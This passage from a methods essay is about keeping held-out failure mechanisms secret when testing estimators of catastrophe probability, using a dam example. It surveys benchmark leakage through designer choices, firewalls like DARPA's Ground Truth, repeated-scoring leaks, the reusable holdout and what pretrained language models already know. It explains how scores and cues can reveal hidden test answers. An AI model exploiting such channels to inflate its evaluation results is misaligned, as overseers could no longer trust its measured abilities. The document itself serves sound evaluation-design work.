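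The builders also choose which mechanisms to test. Each must be possible to infer from the permitted knowledge, but if the builders judge this by asking a colleague, they will mostly keep mechanisms that engineers already know. ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar filter, including a game only if at least two of ten human testers finish it. That makes sense for a comparison with people, but for dams it would remove the failures that people tend to overlook. The numerical check on the permitted knowledge, described earlier, avoids this problem.

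Mechanisms can also be too similar. Under ARC-AGI-3's criterion, two games are too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The simplified dam might well fail this test, because overtopping and erosion are both calculated as the chance that a yearly peak exceeds some limit. An estimator that has learned this calculation for floods only has to find the right limit for seepage, which is easier than inferring an unknown mechanism.

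### What happens when researchers vary the test

Causal machine learning has the best evidence on how much the designer's choices affect results. Poinsot and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with IHDP, a standard benchmark that combines real records with simulated outcomes. Researchers kept the records but changed the outcome formula to make the treatment effect linear. This small change reordered the methods, including which one came first. Poinsot and colleagues found similar instability in RealCause, the data-generating tool mentioned earlier, where the best method under one random seed could be among the worst under another.

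They also tested CausalNF, a neural network that estimates what would have happened in an individual case under different conditions. The method assumes that causal rules are smooth and reversible, but breaking this assumption in two ways did not noticeably increase its errors. They then trained it on two worlds that produce identical observations but differ in what would have happened under other conditions. CausalNF always settled on the same world, so its errors were large whenever the other was true. A designer who tested only on the world it settled on would have reported that the method was accurate.

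Testing on a single hand-picked erosion world can hide an estimator's bias. If the permitted knowledge fits rates of both 0.004 and 0.0004, and the builders chose 0.004, an estimator that always leans towards the higher rate will look well calibrated to them.

Poinsot and colleagues ask researchers to state which causal models, questions and training data a synthetic test covers, how the program generates examples, and how often each kind of example comes up. Researchers often leave out the last two. Some of the same team then built a generator along these lines, described in *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025). The user declares a space of possible worlds, and the program draws causal models, data and questions from it at random.

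The paper compares four methods on 500 random models from each space, with five questions per model. In worlds with linear rules, a method called DCM had the lowest average error, 0.15, compared with 0.42 to 0.46 for the others, and another method, VACA, failed to give a usable answer in 53% of cases. In worlds where small neural networks supplied the rules, VACA had the lowest error, 0.009, and DCM had the highest, 0.028. The paper presents these results as demonstrations, not a definitive ranking, but they do show that the best method depended on the kind of rule chosen.

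These experiments measured errors in causal effects, so the sizes of those errors don't carry over to catastrophe probabilities, but the lesson about design probably does. Which estimator performs best may depend on whether builders write erosion as a sudden threshold or as gradual wear.

Varying only the noise would not reveal this. Ferdous and Gani ran ten evaluations for each setup in their benchmark but kept the causal weights fixed, so the spread in their results reflects only noise, as they point out. Similarly, 100 test dams with the same erosion rule and threshold count as only one test of that rule.

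### When the developer knows the test

The estimator's design can also leak the answer. A trainer might know that the builders have held out a water-driven mechanism, and add a component that calculates how often each pressure in the dam might exceed some limit. The training data contain no erosion, but the trainer knew about erosion when she designed the estimator. Her design is a tuning choice, so it is part of the training signal.

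Such an estimator lacks what Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls *developer-aware generalization*, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. *System-centric generalization* requires only that the situations be new to the system, so the developer may have already solved the problem and built in the solution. Developers can do this unintentionally. Mayank Kejriwal, a researcher at the University of Southern California, says in Cohen's *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2024) that developers' strategies, "whether you know it or not, are designed for that benchmark".

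It is hard to say how large the effect is. Most of the evidence comes from ARC, the series of puzzle benchmarks that Chollet started with his 2019 paper. For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers hired researchers to build harnesses, software that guides a model's play, around three public games. They then ran the harnesses on the rest of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The organisers conclude that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither of these games is among the three targets they name, so the comparison mainly shows that the designer's ideas greatly improved the score on a game they happened to fit, without helping on the other.

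*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on the earlier, non-interactive ARC tests typically drop by 10% to 20% from public to private tasks, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covers give both scores. The developer of the solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) designed and tuned it on public tasks, but its score fell by only about 3 percentage points on private ones, from 76.1% to 72.9%. The small drop is good evidence against memorised solutions but weaker evidence about developer knowledge in Chollet's sense, because the developer knew what kind of puzzle the private tasks would contain.

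The remedy is to fix the estimator's design before anyone chooses the held-out mechanism. This costs the trainers the chance to repair a design that turns out to be unsuitable, and it only works if the mechanism is still undecided at that point. (Who may know what, and how much feedback the trainers get, is a question of organisation.)

### Drawing the mechanism from a published grammar

Builders can keep their preferences from deciding the mechanism by drawing it at random. To do this, they need a grammar, which is a list of parts and rules for combining them. A small grammar for dams might have six driving forces (such as seepage or frost), five ways the material can respond, four kinds of damage and three routes from damage to collapse, which combine into 360 mechanisms. One of these is internal erosion, in which seepage passes a threshold and removes soil, and the erosion reinforces itself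 until the dam breaks. The builders can then use a random seed to draw the mechanism, its threshold and the training cutoffs together.

Several recent generators work in a similar way. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a synthetic collection of medical records for testing AI scientists, one seed sets the causes of disease, their strengths and the biases planted in the data. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) uses a seed to draw worlds with 44 to 72 hidden variables and several families of rules, including thresholds and plateaus. *CausalArena* (2026) has 1,000 configurations and 16 families of mechanisms, and varies the factors that could otherwise become "implicit generator priors".

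Many randomly drawn mechanisms won't work as test catastrophes. Some never destroy a dam, but builders can keep these as worlds where nothing happens even at the end of the range. Others can't be inferred from the permitted knowledge. Builders should reject these using a numerical rule set before the first draw, and report how many they rejected. If the rule removes 350 of 360 mechanisms, the final set depends more on the rule than on the random draw.

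Mechanisms may also behave differently from their design. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests AI models in worlds with altered physical laws. An audit of its generator found that one family of worlds had an unintended conserved quantity resembling energy, and that another was too sparse to show the intended contrast. The researchers excluded both families from their main analysis pending further checks.

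Training takes the most resources, because the builders have to retrain the estimator for every draw, in a world without the held-out mechanism. Even ten draws give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If an estimator succeeds on nine of ten random mechanisms, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to over 99%. Holding out several mechanisms from one training run requires less retraining, but it also removes more of what the estimator could have learned from.

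Chollet has a more basic objection to generated tests. If one program produces every task, a developer who works out that program can solve them all or generate unlimited practice material. He therefore preferred tasks made by hand. In the dam example, a trainer who had the grammar could simulate all 360 mechanisms, including the one meant to be held out.

But tasks made by hand may also have a grammar. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that a later set of generators uses a single library of 160 basic functions to reproduce the rules of all 400 training tasks in the first ARC test. In the paper's own experiment, the practice and held-out tasks shared this library. Before training on the practice tasks, a language model solved 18 of 100 held-out tasks in a given harness, and afterward it solved 47 to 52. Part of the gain came from learning to use the harness, but the researchers conclude that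 the model had also learned something about the puzzles. Similarly, an estimator trained on some of a grammar's mechanisms could benefit from the parts they share with the held-out mechanism.

Builders can limit this by reserving some parts of the grammar for the test, as in ARC-AGI-3, whose 110 private games are deliberately different from its 25 public ones. They can also wait until training ends to publish the grammar. Reviewers still need it to judge how likely the draw was to produce erosion or something close to it.

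### If the grammar is also a designer's choice

A critic can reply that the grammar can also leak the answer, because whoever wrote it knew how dams fail. If four of the six driving forces involve water, most random draws will involve water, and an estimator biased towards water will do well.

This is true, and no grammar is neutral. Even drawing evenly from all possible rules favours some kinds of rule. For example, there are 256 ways to assign one of four levels of damage to each of four soils, but only 24 of them, or 9%, give every soil a different level. With ten soils and ten levels, the share falls to 0.04%. Panayiotou and colleagues found the same problem in their own generator. They prove that, with sufficiently flexible discrete rules, it can produce any dataset in the declared space. But some kinds, such as linear models, hardly ever come up unless the user asks for them. They say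 it is impossible to balance all properties perfectly at once.

A published grammar is still better than an unstated preference, because the builders can count it as permitted knowledge. The estimator is then allowed to use the fact that four in six driving forces involve water, and only information about which mechanism the seed drew counts as leakage. The constant-answer baseline can use the same fact, so an estimator gets no credit for favoring water. Nobody can make this correction for a hand-picked mechanism, because nobody can write down the odds that the builders would have picked something else.

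The builders can also measure how much the estimator's accuracy depends on who wrote the grammar. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) does a similar test for causal discovery. It trains a model on one family of rules and tests it on another, keeping the networks and noise the same. For dams, a second author would write a separate grammar without seeing the first, and the builders would test the estimator on mechanisms from both. This roughly doubles the design work, and the two authors may still leave out the same things. But if the average logarithmic error is 0.3 on the first grammar and 0.9 on the second, the estimator has mostly learned the first author's ideas about how dams fail.

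## Separating the builders from the trainers

Even a mechanism drawn at random can leak through the people who know the draw. Suppose a trainer asks a builder for the grain sizes of the soils in ten training dams. The builder usually replies within an hour, but this time he takes three days and adds a note asking her not to read too much into the numbers. No file mentions erosion, but the delay and the note give the trainer a good reason to work on seepage. A refusal to answer, or news that the builders have hired a soil scientist, can reveal just as much.

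Several research programmes have put barriers between the people who hide something and the people who have to find it. They are good models for organising a test, though nobody seems to have measured how much leakage the barriers prevented.

### A firewall around four simulated societies

The most thorough example is Ground Truth, a DARPA programme that tested social science methods on simulated societies (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022, *The Ground Truth program*). Four simulation teams each built one society: daily life in a city, a system of financial governance, a population facing a disaster, and a geopolitical conflict. Three research teams studied these societies without knowing their causal rules. Two took all nine tests, while the third reanalysed data from the first round to find out how much the choice of data mattered. An evaluation team relayed and filtered every message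 between the simulation and research teams.

The programme ran for 30 months and had three rounds. In each round, the research teams had to explain a society's causal structure, predict its behaviour and prescribe actions that would reach some goal. The questions listed by Naugle (2020) include whether a certain person will survive the hurricane. A test went as follows:

1. The simulation team prepared a first package of data with a written introduction.
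2. The research teams asked for more data, for example from a survey of the simulated people or an experiment on them. The evaluation team checked each request, logged it and passed it on.
3. The simulation team carried out the request and sent the data to the evaluation team, which checked them before forwarding them. Questions and answers took the same route.
4. The research teams submitted their results and received overall scores. They learned, for instance, what fraction of their causal diagram was correct, but not which parts.

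The evaluation team also kept the teams' identities secret as far as it could. The simulation teams were not allowed to release the causal rules. Naugle and colleagues report that the research teams tried to get them anyway, and see those attempts as justification for the firewall.

In *Does big data serve policy?*, Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022) report that the evaluators' decisions to release or withhold information led their team to speculate about a hidden "metagame". The team wondered whether DARPA really wanted better war games, or wanted to see if social scientists would notice a process that doesn't exist in the real world. This speculation hurt the team's work, but similar speculation might help trainers identify a held-out mechanism. If the evaluators refuse three questions about seepage and none about spillway gates, the trainers can infer that the mechanism probably involves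 seepage. Evaluators should therefore write their rules for refusals before anyone draws the mechanism, and apply them to all candidates alike.

Variable names also caused trouble. In the simulated city, "has Child" meant only that a person had higher expenses, but researchers inferred that the city had families. The simulation team renamed its variables for the second round. An accurate name can just as easily reveal a mechanism, so an evaluator has to check the wording in data packages as well as the numbers.

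### What the research teams achieved

*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) gives the scores of the two teams that took every test.

| Task | Measure | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Explain: find the variables | Share of proposed variables that existed | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| | Share of existing variables found | 0.06 to 0.62 |
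| Explain: find the causal links | Share of proposed links that existed | 0 to 0.43 |
| | Share of existing links found | 0 to 0.27 |
| Predict | Share of acceptable answers | 0.04 to 0.75 |
| Prescribe | Share of acceptable answers | 0.25 to 1.00 |

The prediction and prescription scores leave out the geopolitical conflict because a problem with that simulation's results prevented evaluation. The high prescription scores are also less impressive than they look. In Naugle's 2020 slides, a prescription succeeded if it moved the outcome in the desired direction, which a random action might do about half the time.

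No team found more than 27% of the causal links in any society. A team that had been given the full rules would very likely have found more, so the firewall probably prevented any large leak. Small leaks could have gone unnoticed, and the size of the firewall's effect is unknown because there was no comparison group without one.

The scores also show that good predictions don't require much causal knowledge. In the last round, the Johns Hopkins team gave acceptable answers to 75% of the prediction questions about the financial society after finding only 15% of its causal links. The research teams said their prediction methods largely ignored what they had learned about causes. An estimator could likewise get close to a dam's failure probability without inferring erosion.

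### Novelties the developers had not seen

In Ground Truth, the hidden rules had already shaped the data that the teams studied. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme comes closer to a held-out mechanism, because its AI agents had to cope with changes absent from their training. DARPA's announcement, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised research in which the same people develop a solution and invent the novelty it has to handle. In SAIL-ON, some teams built software to generate novelties, different teams built the agents, and a government team independently checked the agents.

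DARPA wanted novelties that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict. But it also told the novelty builders to give the agent developers their generator software, documentation and technical support, and it scheduled meetings of all the teams about every six months.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes one way to keep test novelties from an agent's developers. Its platform, GNOME, changes the rules or board of Monopoly. Anyone can download an example novelty generator to practise on, but the evaluators keep their test generator private. An agent plays a series of games, and the novelty appears in every game from a point its developers don't know in advance. A novelty may be as small as a new colour for Boardwalk, the most expensive property. Normally a player must own both blue properties before building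 on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build on it without owning the other.

The evaluators had about 45 to 50 such novelties and occasionally released small sets of used ones so that developers could improve their agents for the rest. They also relied on the developers' good faith not to let agents exploit accidental cues in the software, such as a change in the format of the game's data. Kejriwal and Thomas don't claim that the platform made such exploitation impossible.

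*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent built by one of the developer teams. The agent won 76% of games against three simple opponents before any novelty appeared. The evaluators never gave the team the list of novelties, but the team knew the broad categories.

| Kind of novelty | Trials in which the agent detected it (easy / medium / hard) | Games won (easy / medium / hard) |
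|---|---|---|
| Attribute, such as a different rent | 90% / 90% / 75% | 70% / 94% / 62% |
| Class, such as a new type of property | 40% / 47% / 48% | 71% / 65% / 29% |
| Representation, such as a rearranged board | 52% / 32% / 32% | 75% / 78% / 82% |

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had designed the agent to track rents, dice and similar attributes, and it was best at detecting changes to them. It did worst on the hard class novelties, where the best competitor won 43% of games. Some of these changes may simply be harder to notice, but we would expect the same pattern if the developers had prepared for the novelties they could imagine. Keeping the individual novelties secret doesn't prevent this when developers know the categories. For dams, knowing that the category is "a failure caused by water inside the embankment" rules out two of the four candidates.

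Builders also need a steady supply of new material. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports that a later agent faced more than 60 novelties of three further types in an external evaluation. The evaluators introduced one novelty at a time to make clear which change the agent was responding to.

SAIL-ON's win rates are weak evidence about catastrophe estimates, because its agents could adapt over many games with the same novelty, while the dam estimator has to give its estimate before it has encountered any erosion failures.

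### Blind tests in physics

Physicists have gone further and hidden from analysts whether the data contained any planted signals at all. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, and its European partner Virgo did this before either had detected a real wave. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed that a few selected colleagues could secretly add one false signal, several or none. The number would stay in a sealed envelope until the analysis was complete.

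On 16 September 2010, a strong signal that looked like a neutron star spiralling into a black hole appeared in LIGO's data. The scientists alerted partners with telescopes, who took images of the sky over the following days (Laser Focus World, *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*). They calculated that noise would imitate such a signal only about once in 7,000 years. In March 2011, the management revealed that the signal was fake. By then, the scientists had written and approved a paper announcing the discovery (Fairhurst 2012, *The Big Dog “GW event”!*).

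According to a talk by LIGO (2017), the uncertainty was useful because it gave scientists who hoped for a Nobel Prize a reason to doubt the signal, and those who were sure it was a drill a reason to take it seriously. Trainers who know that every sealed world contains a new danger have no such reason for doubt, and may simply raise all their estimates.

Secrecy also hid mistakes in the fake signal. Slides by Hayama (2011) report that the colleagues who made it had used old code, which reversed the sign of one data stream, and a less exact formula for the waves than the analysts used. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, from LIGO's public data archive, lists six blind injections or injection tests from that observing run, and this was the last. So even a procedure that physicists had used or tested several times could produce a signal that differed from a real one.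 In a dam test, an estimator might detect an artefact such as a reversed sign.

The LHC Olympics of 2020 used simulated data from particle collisions. Participants received a simulated background without any signal, plus three "black boxes" to search for unknown particles. They were also warned that the physics behind the background might not exactly match the boxes, which kept the test from duplicating the training conditions. In the rules as *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) gives them, the boxes contained background mixed with "some new signal(s)", but one box contained no signal. Such a false statement makes for a stricter test of judgment, but it would be unfair to an estimator that relies on its specification. LIGO's rule is the better model because it left open whether there was a signal.

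The two tests kept different things secret. The LIGO analysts knew what a merger should look like and had to find one, while the LHC participants didn't know what kind of particle to look for, which is closer to an unseen mechanism. This made the difficulty of the LHC test hard to set. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021) says the organisers struggled to choose signals that could be found, but not so easily that existing methods would be enough. Builders of a dam test who want to try out its difficulty need their own solvers, who then have to stay on the builders' side of the firewall.

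### How repeated scoring gives the mechanism away

Even a perfect firewall lets scores through, and the trainers learn something from each one. Suppose they can submit a probability for one erosion dam and receive its logarithmic error to two decimals. They submit 0.0015, the combined risk from overtopping and earthquakes, and get back 1.30. The true probability must then be either 0.0055 or 0.0004. The known mechanisms alone exceed 0.0004, so the trainers know after one score that the answer is 0.0055.

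In Ground Truth, a few scores were enough to change a team's approach. Graziul and colleagues had to pick 200 inhabitants of the simulated city who would form as many friendships as possible among themselves. Members of a random group averaged 5.05 friends each. The rules let the team test four groups and see their scores. The first three scored 6.15, 5.87 and 6.36, but the fourth, which the team chose by looking for clusters of homes, scored 15.04. Encouraged by an outside competitor who had a similar idea, the team used clusters again in its final entry and scored 14.10. This was a legitimate use of feedback, but if the clusters had been a held-out mechanism, the fourth score would have revealed it.

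Coarse feedback slows the leak. A report with $k$ possible values reveals at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one. Singling out one of the 360 mechanisms in the dam grammar takes about 8.5 bits, so trainers need at least nine pass/fail rounds to be certain of the mechanism if all are equally likely. They can estimate the failure probability in fewer rounds. If it lies between 0.001 and 0.1, and an estimate passes when it is within a factor of two, they can submit 0.002, 0.008 and 0.032. If all three fail, the probability is above 0.064.

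Overall fractions like those in Ground Truth are only safe if the teams can't submit often. Suppose a causal diagram has 20 links, 10 of them correct, and scores 0.50. If the team adds one link and submits again, the score rises to 0.52 if the link is real and drops to 0.48 if it isn't, so the team learns whether that link is real. Ground Truth limited this problem by scoring the diagrams only at the end of a test.

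Repeated scoring also inflates trainers' best score, even if they learn nothing about the mechanism. If they submit 100 equally good versions of an estimator, each with a 50% chance of passing on each of 100 test dams, the best version will pass on about 62 by luck. Reporting that score would overstate its ability by about 12 percentage points.

### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and five colleagues designed a method to counter this second problem and analysed it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The trainers have a practice set and never see the holdout set. They can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of worlds in which an estimate is within a factor of two of the truth. A program called Thresholdout compares the averages on the two sets and answers from the holdout only if they clearly differ. It has three settings: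 a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. It draws all its noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale determines how widely the values spread.

1. Add noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. For each question, stop if the budget has run out. Otherwise calculate the practice average and the holdout average.
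3. Add fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$ to the working threshold. If the gap between the averages is no larger than this, return the practice average.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus noise of scale $\sigma$, reduce the budget by one, and draw a new working threshold.

Suppose the builders draw 2,000 worlds, each with its own random mechanism, and give the trainers half of them for practice. They set $T$ to 0.04, $\sigma$ to 0.002 and $B$ to 10.

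| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Practice average | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Holdout average | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Threshold after noise | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| Answer to the trainers | 0.72 | 0.711 |
| Budget left | 10 | 9 |

For version A, the trainers get only a number they could have calculated themselves. For version B, they learn that most of the improvement came from overfitting to the practice worlds. The noise keeps them from working out the details of individual holdout worlds. The proof holds even if the trainers use earlier answers in any way they like to choose each question. The number of holdout worlds it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but faster with the budget. It would require far more than the 1,000 in this example.

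The method is unsuited to protecting a single held-out mechanism, because it is meant to give accurate answers about the whole population of worlds. If all 1,000 holdout dams can fail by erosion at the same rate, that rate is a fact about the population. Trainers could submit 0.0055 for every dam and ask what fraction of these answers are within 10% of the truth. The program would, as designed, return "about 1" and use one unit of budget.

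It works better if every world has its own mechanism, drawn from a published grammar, because facts about the population are then permitted knowledge. But the proof assumes that practice and holdout worlds come from the same distribution. Builders break this assumption if they reserve part of the grammar for the test, and the resulting gaps between the two sets would soon use up the budget.

There is a middle course for competitions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) discusses an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that maintains an accurate leaderboard. It publishes a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin, and its proof depends on how short the record of published results is. The options compare as follows:

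| Method | What trainers can still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable holdout | Anything true of the test worlds as a whole | A large set of worlds, each with its own mechanism |
| Coarse feedback | Up to one bit per pass or fail | Trainers can't tell what to repair |
| Single-use worlds | How the builders tend to design worlds | A new sealed world for every scored attempt |

Single-use worlds are the safest choice for the final test, because the trainers have no later attempt where they could use what they learn. The reusable holdout is better for tests during development, with mechanisms that will never appear in the final test.

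Ground Truth shows what can happen when worlds are not single-use. Its second round used causal rules very similar to those of the first, partly because the first had proved too hard. Teams sometimes scored better on more complex societies, the opposite of what Naugle and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the teams had built on earlier rounds and had more data by then, so the scores don't isolate the effect of complexity.

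### A working protocol

The following protocol combines these practices. It needs an evaluator who belongs to neither side.

1. **Publish the rules.** The builders write down the permitted knowledge, the scoring rule and the number of scored attempts. They give the grammar to the evaluator and publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same string.
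2. **Train without any of the candidates.** None of the mechanisms that the draw could select acts in the training world.
3. **Freeze the estimator.** The trainers hand over the weights, code, prompts and settings, and publish a hash of the whole package. From then on, nobody changes anything.
4. **Draw the mechanism.** The evaluator uses a public random number that didn't exist at the time of the freeze, such as a later lottery result, and a rule announced in advance for turning it into a mechanism.
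5. **Run the test once.** The evaluator publishes the score, the mechanism and the grammar, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
6. **Retire the world.** The mechanism and its close relatives move to the practice set, much as GNOME's evaluators released used novelties.

Drawing the mechanism after the freeze keeps information about the draw out of the training signal. If the list of candidates counts as permitted knowledge, $I(M; D \mid K)$ is therefore zero by construction. But trainers may still have prepared for every candidate on the list, which this definition doesn't count as a leak. Doing so is easy with four candidates but takes much more work with 360.

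The disadvantage is that the training world loses all the candidates, not just one. If that removes too much, the trainers can freeze their design first, and the builders can then draw the mechanism and seal it before training. The training runs without further adjustments. The builders publish a hash of the sealed file so they can prove later that they didn't switch to an easier or harder mechanism. They must add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise a trainer with the grammar could hash all 360 mechanisms in well under a second and see which one matches.

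Throughout the project, the evaluator logs all contact between builders and trainers, including refusals, shared meetings and staff moves between the two groups. Replies go out at fixed times so that a delay doesn't draw attention to a particular question. The log should cover outside helpers too. Graziul and colleagues opened some of their tasks to online competitions with 686 registered participants. It is hard to be sure that none of that many people knows a builder. Reviewers can use the log to compare the estimator's design changes with the conversations that came before them, although it can't prove that no one talked outside it.

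### What secrecy costs and what it cannot fix

Ground Truth involved hundreds of researchers and support staff, and Graziul and colleagues complain that slow handling of requests made experiments risky. A dam test can be much smaller, but it still needs an evaluator who understands both the simulator and the estimator. Freezing also means a trivial bug can ruin an expensive test. GNOME's evaluators therefore ran each agent for a while before the formal evaluation to check that it didn't crash. Builders can run the same check with a retired mechanism.

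Builders' errors are harder to catch because fewer people are allowed to see the sealed material. The reversed sign at LIGO and the conflict simulation that spoiled its own tests are examples. A second builder who has no contact with the trainers should recalculate the true failure probability before the test.

Secrecy doesn't help against knowledge that builders and trainers already share. If they learned from the same textbooks, they will think of the same ways for a dam to fail, and will probably overlook the same ones. A trainer could guess without a leak that a civil engineer would hold out internal erosion. Drawing mechanisms from a grammar makes that guess less useful, but the grammar's author learned from the same textbooks, so the grammar probably has the same gaps.

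Language models can make this worse. Suppose the builders ask a model to suggest a mechanism, the trainers ask the same model which danger to prepare for, and its answer to each is "internal erosion" 40% of the time. Both sides will then settle on erosion in 16% of cases without communicating. If each side picked at random from the 360 mechanisms, they would pick the same one in only 0.3% of cases.

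The same thing can happen in the code. If both sides use the same model to write their seepage routines, it may make the same simplifications in both, which brings back the inverse crime even though the two programs look independent. Both sides should therefore record which models they used and for what, and the author of the test world should use a different model or none. Using a different model only partly solves the problem, because it was probably trained on much of the same engineering literature, as was any pretrained model inside the estimator.

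## Handling what a pretrained model already knows

Suppose the builders have deleted every trace of erosion from the simulator and logged every conversation with the trainers. The trainers then build the estimator on a pretrained language model. If someone asks it what can destroy an earth dam, its answer will almost certainly include internal erosion, because engineers have written about the problem for more than a century and the pretraining data includes some of that writing.

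On its own, this knowledge doesn't count as leakage if the evaluator draws the mechanism at random after pretraining. But like the worked failure rates that the specification forbids, it can let the estimator skip the reasoning being tested. It also makes faint clues more useful. For example, a model trained on text about dams can identify the likely danger from a surplus of seepage sensors. So the written specification has to state how much pretraining knowledge is permitted, and the builders then have to find out what the model actually learned.

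### Unseen animals that the network had already seen

Researchers in image recognition met the same problem in zero-shot learning, where a system has to recognise kinds of objects without any training pictures of them. For example, it learns from pictures of 40 kinds of animal how appearance relates to a list of attributes, then uses the attributes of ten other kinds to identify them in new pictures. Many systems converted the pictures into numbers with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

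In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian and colleagues (2017) compared the supposedly unseen test classes with the 1,000 ImageNet classes used for pretraining. Six of the ten test animals were among those 1,000: the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. The researchers chose new test classes outside the 1,000 and ran 13 methods on both the original and new sets.

| Dataset | Old test classes seen in pretraining | Average accuracy, old test classes | Average accuracy, new test classes |
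|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AWA1) | 6 of 10 | 69.8% | 53.3% |
| Mixed objects (aPY) | 7 of 12 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 6 of 72 | 49.9% | 48.1% |
| Birds (CUB) | 1 of 50 | 45.3% | 44.5% |

On the animals, average accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. SAE, which had ranked first, fell from 80.6% to 53.0% and dropped to ninth, so the overlap had also distorted the ranking.

The difference between the old and new versions may not all be leakage. More than half of the test classes in the mixed-objects dataset overlapped, yet its average score barely changed. The new version also uses different classes, some of which may be easier. The old version provides better evidence, because Xian and colleagues noticed that all methods were more accurate on its overlapping classes than on the others.

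Almost all earlier methods had this error because they used the old test classes, according to *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018). Individual teams could also use pretraining that other researchers didn't know about. For example, a method called SYNC used features for the scene dataset from a network pretrained on a large collection of scenes that included the test classes. Xian and colleagues learned this only by writing to SYNC's developers. SYNC scored 62.8% with those features and 59.1% with ImageNet features.

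Removing only exact matches may still be too lenient. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) also removes test classes that closely resemble a pretraining class in appearance or meaning. The same rule for dams would cover "piping" (another name for internal erosion), sand boiling up behind a flood bank, and the collapse of canal walls. But the cutoff is hard to set, because seepage is also similar to erosion and the estimator needs information about it.

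### Filtering the text and what the filter leaves

The builders could filter out passages about internal erosion and pretrain a new model on the rest, but the filter will miss some. If a collection contains 10,000 such passages and the filter catches 99%, a hundred remain. In the stock market experiment by Meyer and colleagues, seven series out of 484 seemed to be enough to reveal a crash.

Even a perfect filter leaves indirect evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can work out a fact that no single training document contains. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and hidden ones, which were identified only by codes such as "City 50337" for Paris. To make the task harder, they used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one and added noise to the distances. The fine-tuning data included about 5,000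 examples for each of five hidden cities and no other information about them.

The researchers then asked the model which country City 50337 is in, which city it is, and what people eat there, without showing it any distances. The model still gave the correct answers a higher probability than it gave those same answers when asked about a different hidden city. So it had combined the distances during training and linked the result to what it had already learned about Paris.

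Another of their five tasks is closer to estimating a probability. Models trained on individual coin flips could afterwards say whether a coin was biased. A dam model could do the same with insurance records. Suppose each record covers one dam for one year and gives either "no loss" or "loss, cause withheld". No record mentions erosion or a failure rate, but together the records give the total loss rate, and subtracting the rates for overtopping and earthquakes leaves 0.004 for erosion.

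Engineering text contains many other hints. A design manual may limit how coarse the grains of a filter layer can be compared with the soil beside it, which makes little sense unless water can wash soil through the gaps. An inspection form may have a box for cloudy water. Both documents exist because engineers know that erosion happens, even though neither mentions a dam failure.

Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of examples about a few hidden facts, which is far more concentrated than scattered remarks in a library, so their results don't show that a model would pick up such hints from ordinary pretraining. They also call the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models have to learn complicated facts. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so builders shouldn't assume that a newer model will miss what these models missed.

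*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the inference can also run in the other direction, with models using facts stated in earlier training data to explain examples they meet later. For an estimator, the earlier facts might come from a textbook chapter on piping, and the later examples might be the training world's seepage records. Filtering out the chapter removes that source, but a model with enough hints might reconstruct the chapter's contents.

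The builders want the model to keep only the laws of seepage and soil strength, but after filtering it also keeps the indirect hints and the passages that the filter missed.

### Training without any reading

Training an estimator from scratch, only on permitted material, as Sun and colleagues did with their weather networks, removes the engineering literature completely.

A system can infer mechanisms without pretraining, at least in a simple world. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) generates worlds of true-or-false variables, each either set from outside or computed from other variables by a logical rule. The solver gets the results of forcing certain variables to be true or false, and must write rules for the whole world. A program then runs those rules on interventions that the solver wasn't given. The paper tested nine language models and two search programs that have no pretraining.

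| System | All cases right, order of variables given | All cases right, order hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, the best language model here | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Statistical search for links, then for rules | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| Direct search for rules | 59.6% | 53.6% |

The comparison favours the search programs in two ways. The language models had to answer directly, without running code, and the search programs look for rules in the same small logical language that Batzoglou used to write the worlds. The search programs' prior knowledge came from their designer, not from text. An estimator trained from scratch on dams could have the same advantage if its trainers built it to search for yearly peaks that exceed a limit.

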